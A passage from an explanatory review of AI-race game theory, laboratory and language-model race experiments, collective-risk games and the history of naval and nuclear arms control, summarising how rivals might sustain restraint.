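In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh apply similar reasoning to two companies that can change speed at any moment. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a racing company's capability grows. Whenever the more capable company exceeds the safe level of capability, a disaster may end both companies' profits.

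Pacing means slowing capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Whether the companies pace depends on the effective hazard h, the constant rate of disaster that would make a joint race from the safety line worth as much as it actually is:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger even when both race, and permanent pacing can't last.
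- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing for a while even beside a rival that never does.

The boundaries are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. They divide the game in much the same way as the thresholds Roussel and colleagues found, although these companies care only about profit, not harm to outsiders. Greater patience and faster progress in safety both favour pacing.

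The leading company bears the cost of this arrangement because it waits for its rival to catch up before both advance at the speed of safety. In one example with h = 0.9, a leader that slows down for a rival that never slows down earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 if it races at once. The loss is tiny but enough to keep both companies racing when each expects the other to race.

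Fudenberg and Koh also let companies hide new models until they deploy them. If a rival finds out after a delay of L, a company that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. In the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing survives a delay of up to 0.61 time units. At a hazard of 0.6, it survives a delay of only 0.09. These units don't correspond to calendar time, but the comparison suggests that companies facing a milder danger need to find out about each other's work much sooner. When the hazard is above the upper boundary, pacing survives any delay. Outside evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay, which Fudenberg and Koh consider a benefit the companies themselves would want.

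The optimistic result holds only if a disaster would ruin both companies equally, safety research keeps advancing at a known rate, and no lead can settle the contest. If a company expected its lead to put the other out of business, retaliation would again come too late. The model also includes no third company that could enter while the other two wait.

### Stopping a rival by sabotage

If rivals cannot usefully punish a state after it has won decisively, they have to do so before it wins. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed deterrence of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project by hacking it or destroying its data centres. Fudenberg and Koh cite the proposal as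 another way the United States and China might sustain cooperation.

In the repeated game, the threat of sabotage lowers w, the cheat's chance of an unassailable win. To deter cheating, it would have to lower w considerably, because with the payoffs used above even a perfectly patient state would cheat if it still had a better than even chance of winning. For sabotage to work, the saboteur must find the project, recognise its purpose, and set it back for longer than the owner needs to rebuild.

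Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to find, since it would need enormous data centres that other states could observe from outside. But the size of a data centre doesn't show how close the people inside are to superintelligence. AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes current assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often wrong. A state might attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake, or wait for clear evidence and act too late. The threat of attack also gives each side a reason to scatter or hide its computers. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers learned to train a superintelligent system across many sites, or with much less computing power.

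Escalation is a more serious danger. Katzke and Futerman regard a pre-emptive attack as one of the main hazards of a race, since an attacker might gamble that a limited strike would lead only to a limited war. They add that a cyberattack or a conventional strike might be more likely because it seems less likely to provoke full retaliation. But the state under attack may not treat the strike as limited, particularly if it believes that its future security depends on the data centre it has lost. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were groundless.

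Covert sabotage carries less risk of open retaliation but is a weaker deterrent. If engineers blame the damage on their own mistake, their government doesn't learn that it has gone further than its rival will tolerate. When intrusions stay hidden, a state can also enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has compromised its systems.

The threat is credible only if the state making it believes that losing the AI race would be close to fatal. The political scientist James Fearon, whose argument appears in the same paper, thinks that nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A government that agreed with him would have less reason to race and little reason to risk a war over a data centre.

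### How much restraint is worth having

Even if rivals could enforce any agreement, they would still have to decide how much to slow down. In two economic models of this decision, a single planner weighs faster growth against the chance of disaster.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to go back. A planner can't tell in advance whether it will be harmful, but becomes more optimistic with every year that passes without a disaster.

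In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. The planner initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, the average wait is 20 years. The damage would be between one and five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, the planner takes about 40 years to introduce it everywhere. By then, the planner's estimate of the chance of a disaster has fallen to about 3%.

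If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years, partly because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more in the planner's calculation, so a few years' delay matters relatively little. The safest sectors adopt the faster technology sooner, after about 9 years by the model's formula, compared with 18 for the slower one, but the most dangerous sectors adopt it later.

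These long delays depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Both technologies are equally productive at the outset, so waiting sacrifices little output in the early years. The planner also learns about the danger over time even if nobody uses the technology, whereas some hazards of AI may become visible only through use. Acemoglu and Lensman say that early adoption might aid learning, but leave this for later work. Their model also requires the technology to grow more slowly than the 4% discount rate, so it can't represent the explosive growth that some people expect from AI.

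Unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. In the model, a tax based on the danger in each sector would correct this. If regulators can't tax each sector separately, banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time can still be better than no regulation.

Jones, a Stanford economist, supposes in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people run it, with a 1% chance each year of human extinction. They can stop at any point and keep what they have gained. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their average annual consumption of $40,000. Another year of AI therefore carries an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, which is less than the 10% gain, so it is worth continuing. At a 2% risk, the expected loss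 would be 12%, and it would be right to stop at once.

As people get richer, they value each year of life more highly relative to further consumption, so at some point they should stop. When that point comes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. These are Jones's results for a 1% annual risk:

| γ | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
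|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| **2** | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| **3** | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Economists commonly use values of γ across this range, and raising it from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk of human extinction from one in three to one in 25. When γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption adds only a limited amount to wellbeing, so the prospect of unlimited wealth does little to justify the risk. If AI also cut death rates, however, a cautious planner could accept a large risk of extinction, because the gain and the loss would both be measured in years of life.

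Jones made up the 1% and 2% risks and doesn't claim to know the right answer. Waiting doesn't make AI any safer in his simple model, so the model leaves out the main purpose of a temporary pause. It is more useful for showing why well-informed people might disagree. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption. For that person, a 2% risk is as bad as losing 5% of a year's consumption, so the 10% gain is worth taking, while the average American would stop immediately. A rich state and a poorer one could therefore agree about the danger and still want to stop at different points.

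## Experiments and simulations of races and shared dangers

The models described so far assume that players know the payoffs and choose the best reply. Researchers have also run small versions of these games with paid volunteers, who often play more or less cautiously than the models predict.

### A race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports a laboratory race run by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, one of the modellers behind *To regulate or not*. Two players each run a company. In every round, both choose safe or unsafe development before seeing the other's choice. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step, and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Each player earns 1 point if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race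 has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

Whoever has gone furthest when the race ends wins 100 points, and tied players share them. Only a winner, outright or tied, risks a setback, which wipes out everything that player has earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that Domingos and Han set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who was unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

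The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules, and how often people acted unsafely from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against an always-safe rival | Unsafe choices by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

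The 340 people who completed the experiment came from Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. In Han's earlier model, teams with the same speed advantage become careful without a rule once the risk passes 78%, so one would expect more care from participants at the top risk level, 90%. At that level they still chose unsafe development more than half the time, although two players who always did so would each expect 7 points instead of 59.

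The fourth column suggests why. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe choice in nine rounds carries only a 10% risk, and it wins the whole prize if the rival makes only safe choices. The temptation to make a single unsafe choice was therefore almost as strong at a maximum risk of 90% as at 10%. The result shows only that people responded weakly to a danger that grew in small steps, not that they ignore danger.

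Before collecting data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect their play. Neither prediction held. The researchers later added the 10% level, where people played significantly less carefully than at the other two.

Their other findings came from exploring the data afterwards. The clearest pattern is imitation, with the odds of an unsafe choice about 2.4 times as high in the round after a rival's unsafe choice. But in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

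The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest analysis, each additional step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice, but only when both players had just chosen safely. When a player had just chosen unsafely against a safe rival, a larger lead was associated with higher odds of an unsafe choice. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly less careful. The rules also give players who are behind a special reason to take risks, since a player who loses the race can't suffer a setback. A real AI company in second place would not have that protection if its own system could cause a disaster.

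The 100-point prize was worth £2. People may gamble more freely with £2 than a board of directors would with a company, though directors also have far more to win. Nobody outside the race could be hurt, and neither player's setback harmed the other, so the experiment tested how people treat a risk to themselves under competition, not how they would treat a risk to everyone.

### Language models in the same race

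*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same game, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56% of the time. The rates for OpenAI's models were 17% for GPT-5-nano and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and those for Anthropic's were 22% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

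GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not play like a person. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted people's choices, but only 7% in the equivalent model for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Opus 5 played unsafely almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is much closer to how a calculating player would behave than the human volunteers came. An evolutionary model of the game, with strong selection for the highest earnings, predicts unsafe play 99% of the time at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The volunteers' rate of unsafe play barely changed between 60% and 90% risk.

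People also varied more in how they played. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. The humans used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

The researchers then ran races of three, four and five companies, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Formal models mostly predict that races with more companies are more dangerous. These results give that prediction little support, but they don't refute it, because each combination of model, risk level and number of companies had only ten races, and adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

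These results may be weak evidence of settled dispositions. Describing the executive of a model's company as a risk-taker rather than as cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's appetite for risk, by contrast, had almost no connection with how they played. Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time, which suggests that a model can make plausible moves while losing track of who is ahead.

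*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on single decisions instead of a long race, using 1,535 invented scenarios, each built on a standard two-player game. In one, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. In 39% of cases, the models did not choose the action that was best for the two sides combined. They chose it 47% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas and 57% in stag hunts, or assurance games.

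The models varied widely around these averages. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Cobben and colleagues improved outcomes by up to 31% by changing the game, and adding a mediator worked best. GPT-5.1, one of the 15 models tested, also wrote and screened the scenarios. The scenarios spelled out the payoffs, but real officials seldom know which game they are in. The benchmark matters for restraint mainly if governments or companies start taking strategic advice from such systems, in which case their choice of model could matter a good deal.

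### Groups that must pay to avert a loss

In a race, one player's caution gives the others a chance to get ahead. Other experiments remove the prize for winning and test whether people will pay to prevent a disaster that would hurt all of them. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed the best-known version in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. The players were undergraduates, according to Popular Science (2008), and played in groups of six.

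Each player started with €40 and in each of ten rounds put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, the players lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. The experimenters promised to spend a successful group's contributions on a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so contributing had a small real effect outside the experiment.

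A player who gives €2 every round pays a fair share and keeps €20. A player who gives nothing, in a group that fails, keeps on average €36 if the risk is 10%, €20 if it is 50% and €4 if it is 90%. Paying is plainly in the group's interest only at 90%. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that most groups across the experiment missed the target. Failure at 10% may have been good judgement, so the ten groups that faced a 90% risk are more informative. Inter Press Service reported that five of them reached €120, all barely.

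Half of the groups had an expected loss of almost all their money, which they could have avoided if each player had contributed €20. Any player could hope that the others would cover a shortfall, and players who fell behind on contributions early made it harder for the others to believe the group could still reach the target. Communication seems to help maintain that belief. In a later experiment on collective risk, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could tell each other how they felt and what they expected got better results. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group was behind, but didn't change the behavior of committed free riders.

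### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's groups knew exactly how much they had to contribute. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when groups don't know this. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few, each member lost €15.

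In the simplest version, the group needed 150 chips to avoid the disaster. If all ten students give 15, each pays €6 and receives €7.50 back. A student who gives nothing while the other nine give 15 saves the €6 but loses €15 to the disaster and €0.75 in returns. Nobody gains by cheating if everyone else can be relied on, which makes this an assurance game.

In another version, the number of chips needed to avoid disaster was equally likely to fall anywhere from 100 to 200. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Avoiding 1% of a €15 loss is worth €0.15, so with the €0.05 return the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1, while the whole group gains €2. If everyone gave all 20 chips, each student would end with €30, compared with €16 if nobody gave any. But each does better by leaving the €1 chips to others, so the uncertainty turns an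 assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Students proposed a group target and pledged an amount before they contributed, though neither was binding. Ten groups played each version.

| | Groups that avoided disaster | Mean pledge per student | Mean contribution per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Danger point and damage known** | 8 of 10 | 14.7 chips | 15.1 chips |
| **Damage uncertain (€10 to €20)** | 10 of 10 | 14.4 chips | 15.6 chips |
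| **Danger point uncertain** | 0 of 10 | 15.8 chips | 7.7 chips |
| **Both uncertain** | 0 of 10 | 15.5 chips | 8.0 chips |

Groups that didn't know the danger point pledged slightly more than groups that did, but gave about half as much. When the point was known, 98% of students gave at least what they had pledged, and only two groups failed, each because one member fell far short. When the point was uncertain, around four in five students gave less than they had pledged. Only four of those 20 groups gave enough to have any chance of escape. That chance was at most 20%, and all four lost when a wheel was spun.

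The students were less selfish than the theory predicts, since it implies they should have contributed nothing. They most often gave ten chips, which used up their cheap ones. As in Domingos and Han's race, a person's attitude to risk had no discernible effect, and the structure of the game mattered much more.

Half of Milinski's 90% groups failed even though they knew the danger point. Their results probably differ from Barrett and Dannenberg's for two reasons. Barrett and Dannenberg let players announce targets and pledges, and they consider communication essential to success. Preventing the loss also brought a better return in their game, where a fair share cost €6 and returned €7.50 if everyone paid theirs. In Milinski's game, a fair share cost half of a player's money.

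Uncertainty does not always cause this collapse. With the payoffs above, buying an expensive chip is in a player's own interest if the possible danger points span fewer than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested for a dividing line of this kind and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it. Groups facing an uncertain danger point still cooperate more than groups facing none, according to a survey of later experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

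A worse disaster could also restore cooperation. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, each percentage point of safety would be worth €0.95 to the buyer, and the expensive chips would pay for themselves even across the full range from 100 to 200. This agrees with the models by Roussel and colleagues and by Grace, in which enough fear of a disaster turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game where cooperation is easier. Whether rivals cooperate therefore depends heavily on how they picture the danger. Those who expect AI to cause serious but bearable harm at some unknown level of capability are in the position of the students who failed, while those who expect extinction may not be.

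The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which pace themselves successfully, know exactly which level of capability is safe, but nobody knows that for advanced AI. Developers and governments can still choose a limit. They can cap compute or set a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a developer must have stated safeguards in place before going further. But a chosen limit doesn't deter people the way the 150-chip threshold did. The students kept to 150 because stopping short would have cost each of them €15 at once, whereas a company that goes slightly past an agreed cap may suffer nothing. The agreement therefore needs monitoring and penalties to deter violations. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion for climate treaties and recommend trade restrictions against countries that stay out, like those used in the ozone agreement.

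Science could instead narrow the range. On this evidence, evaluations that showed roughly where dangerous abilities begin would help cooperation more than further proof of how bad the damage might be, since uncertainty about the damage made no significant difference to how much the students gave.

The players were all students who started with the same endowment and could lose only the money the experimenters had given them. States and AI companies differ in wealth, in how much they expect to suffer and in how far ahead they are. They also have years in which to negotiate, punish and change their minds, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students contributed once, so a group that saw its pledges broken had no second chance. Repeated dealings might help some of the failed groups succeed, but might also give a leader time to win. The experiments differ most from an AI race in having no leader.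 Nobody in these groups could profit from the others' restraint by reaching the danger point first with a valuable product.

### Role-play with rival states and companies

In the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, players act for governments and technology companies as AI advances over several simulated years, and they can race, spy, bargain or sign treaties. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, but keeping those agreements robust was a recurring challenge. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and unexpected crises could abruptly change its course.

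The pattern fits the laboratory evidence, in which people readily promise restraint and then struggle to keep it up. But recurring themes in facilitators' experience don't provide a success rate to compare with Barrett and Dannenberg's 18 groups out of 20. Facilitators also control the simulated world. If they believe that AI will advance fast and that uncoordinated races end badly, players will meet fast progress and bad endings, and an agreement to slow down will look wise. Players in the same exercise could conclude that there was little reason to stop if the facilitator expected gradual progress and manageable accidents. Players also don't lose a job, an election or a company when they agree to hold back, which probably makes agreement easier to reach in a game than between the people they represent.

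## Weapons that states limited, and weapons they did not

In the collective-risk experiments, students who broke their pledges lost a few euros. Governments have made similar pledges about weapons that they thought they might need to survive. Historians and political scientists explain in four ways why some of those pledges held:

- States give up only weapons of low military value, so a limit should fail once the weapon becomes useful.
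- Deterrence holds states back because they expect the enemy to answer in kind, so they should use the weapon against enemies who can't.
- Limits depend on verification, so they should exist only where each side can see cheating without exposing its own secrets.
- A moral taboo makes officials refuse a weapon even when it would help them, so a limit should survive a rise in the weapon's value.

### What inspectors learn

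In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms agreements are rare because states often refuse the inspections that would remove the fear of cheating. In their account, states refuse because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

In their model, one state promises not to build a weapon. In any period it can spend k on a secret attempt, which succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the other state notices it with probability τ. G is what the cheat gains from success compared with getting caught and punished, and S is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount for time, the first state keeps its promise if

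[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating. Suppose λ is 10%, k is 0.5, S is 5 and G is 20. The promise then holds if the other state would notice a failed attempt at least 22% of the time. If the weapon becomes more valuable and G rises to 50, the required detection rate is 89%, and if G rises to 60, no amount of monitoring is enough.

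Inspections raise τ, but they also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. If this advantage is large enough, that state does better to break the agreement and exploit what it has learned. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the state being inspected.

### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

In 1922 governments still measured naval power in battleships. That year the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five agreed to build none for ten years. They also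 gave up ships they valued, scrapping dozens, some of them half built.

The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed any, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one soon. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but not a large one. Coe and Vaynman show from British and American records that armies and air forces were harder to limit. A country with conscription could call up trained men at short notice, and a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers.

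States reached no agreement to limit armies or air forces, although inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in defeated Germany. Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. American officials feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about the defences of the Philippines.

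Visibility made the naval limits possible, but Japan had other reasons to accept a smaller fleet. Like the other signatories, it wanted to save money, and the treaty stopped the United States and Britain from building new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which left Japan strong near home. The signatories then competed in building cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty extended the ceilings to cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies.

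Many Japanese officers resented the Washington treaty's ratio, and they gained influence after Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

Japan announced its withdrawal in advance, so better monitoring would not have saved the treaty. In the repeated games described earlier, a state complies because it prefers joint restraint to a renewed race, but by 1934 Japan's leaders preferred the race. The battleship case therefore supports the verification explanation for how a limit begins and the incentive explanation for how it ends.

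### The Baruch Plan

Unlike the naval treaties, which let every signatory keep battleships, the 1946 American plan for atomic weapons would eventually have left no state with a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how that plan became official policy within a year of Hiroshima and explains why it failed.

A group of experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer drafted the first version, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. They thought inspections alone could not control atomic energy, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The plants would be spread among countries so that no state would have them all if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

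Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it harsher. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and left much of the mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with states destroying all atomic weapons within three months and punishing violators under their own laws. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

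The order of the plan's steps was a serious problem. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supply. The plan asked it to disclose both its progress and its supply before the United States decided whether to continue. By complying, the Soviet government might also have given the United States a list of targets for its bombers.

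Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of international control "overdetermined". They doubt that any monitoring system could have given the United States enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe with a small army, and many backed international control only if their country gave up nothing. Stalin had committed himself in August 1945 to building a Soviet bomb, and he opposed foreign inspectors. Quarrels over Poland and Iran and the discovery of Soviet spies reduced trust. More skilful diplomacy would probably not have changed the result, but it might have been different if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two sides had been equal in military strength.

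The paper warns that this is a single case and that historians know less about the Soviet side. Even so, the case gives little support to the idea that shared fear leads rivals to cooperate, because both governments kept working on their bombs during the talks.

Americans' confidence in their lead also made an agreement less appealing. In 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with a car. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the United States responded by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Together, the two countries had fewer than 20 warheads in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

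Several American generals, and for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured a preventive war to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the United States held back partly because the public was tired of war and partly because officials believed the Soviet Union was years behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that writers on AI governance tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning.

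### Nuclear tests and the number of nuclear states

Later nuclear agreements required less. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from outside their territory. They left underground tests legal because a small one could look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

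The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers went on to carry out more tests underground than they had above ground. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. A 1996 treaty against all nuclear test explosions has never come into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not. Between 1999 and 2025, only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon. In February 2026, an American diplomat accused China of testing in secret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

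Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency account for their nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine: the original five (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

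The treaty explains only part of the difference. Kennedy was giving a warning, and many of the countries that could have built a bomb never decided that they wanted one. Others relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work in the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. By then the Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so its government had less use for the bombs. Researchers have used statistics to try to separate the treaty's effect from these other causes.

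The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked worst with the states that had the strongest motive to build a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its declared sites, and the inspectors discovered how far the programme had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then asked states to accept wider inspections, including visits to undeclared sites.

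Iraq's later conduct shows why a state without banned weapons may still turn inspectors away. Iraq had given them up, but it obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that guarded him and had concealed Iraq's weapons work. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared for his life with good reason, since the United States was trying to organise his overthrow and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. American leaders took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

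### From counting silos to the end of New START

The superpowers began to cap their own arsenals once they could count each other's missiles without inspectors. American and Soviet talks on a freeze failed in 1964. By 1972 both sides had satellites that could photograph missile silos, and they agreed to limit launchers in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted several to each missile. The world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986.

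Satellites could not keep track of medium-range missiles on trucks. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning these missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. American officials later realised that this would also let Soviet inspectors into the most secret American factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 gave inspectors less access. At one missile factory, for instance, the Americans could use a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type but revealed nothing else about it. The Soviet leadership under Mikhail Gorbachev had meanwhile decided that its generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

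Gorbachev's rise may have mattered as much as the sensor. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leaders or by social unrest can make arms control possible, according to a summary by New Books Network. The end of the Cold War reduced the incentive to keep huge arsenals, and the world total of nuclear warheads has since fallen to about 12,000. When rivalry revived, the United States accused Russia of deploying a missile banned by the 1987 treaty, and it left the treaty in 2019.

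Sceptics see a pattern in such cases. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, argues that hostile states won't limit weapons they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington is usually reluctant to punish violations because it wants to protect the negotiations (NIPP 2026). War on the Rocks, an online journal of security policy, has published the opposite view, that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. The 1972 agreement supports the second view on timing, since the superpowers signed it while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War.

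New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) reports that both governments nevertheless said they continued to respect the limits. For the treaty's last three years, the limits depended on each side's intelligence about the other and its wish not to start a build-up.

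Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump ignored the offer and called for a new treaty that would include China. American officials also complained that New START left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. China refuses to accept limits until the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals substantially, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The Los Angeles Times puts China's stock at more than 600 warheads, up from about 200 in 2020. Kang puts the American and Russian totals at more than 5,000 each. Fox News gives about 4,000 each, probably because its figure leaves out retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

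In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports no limits or timetable.

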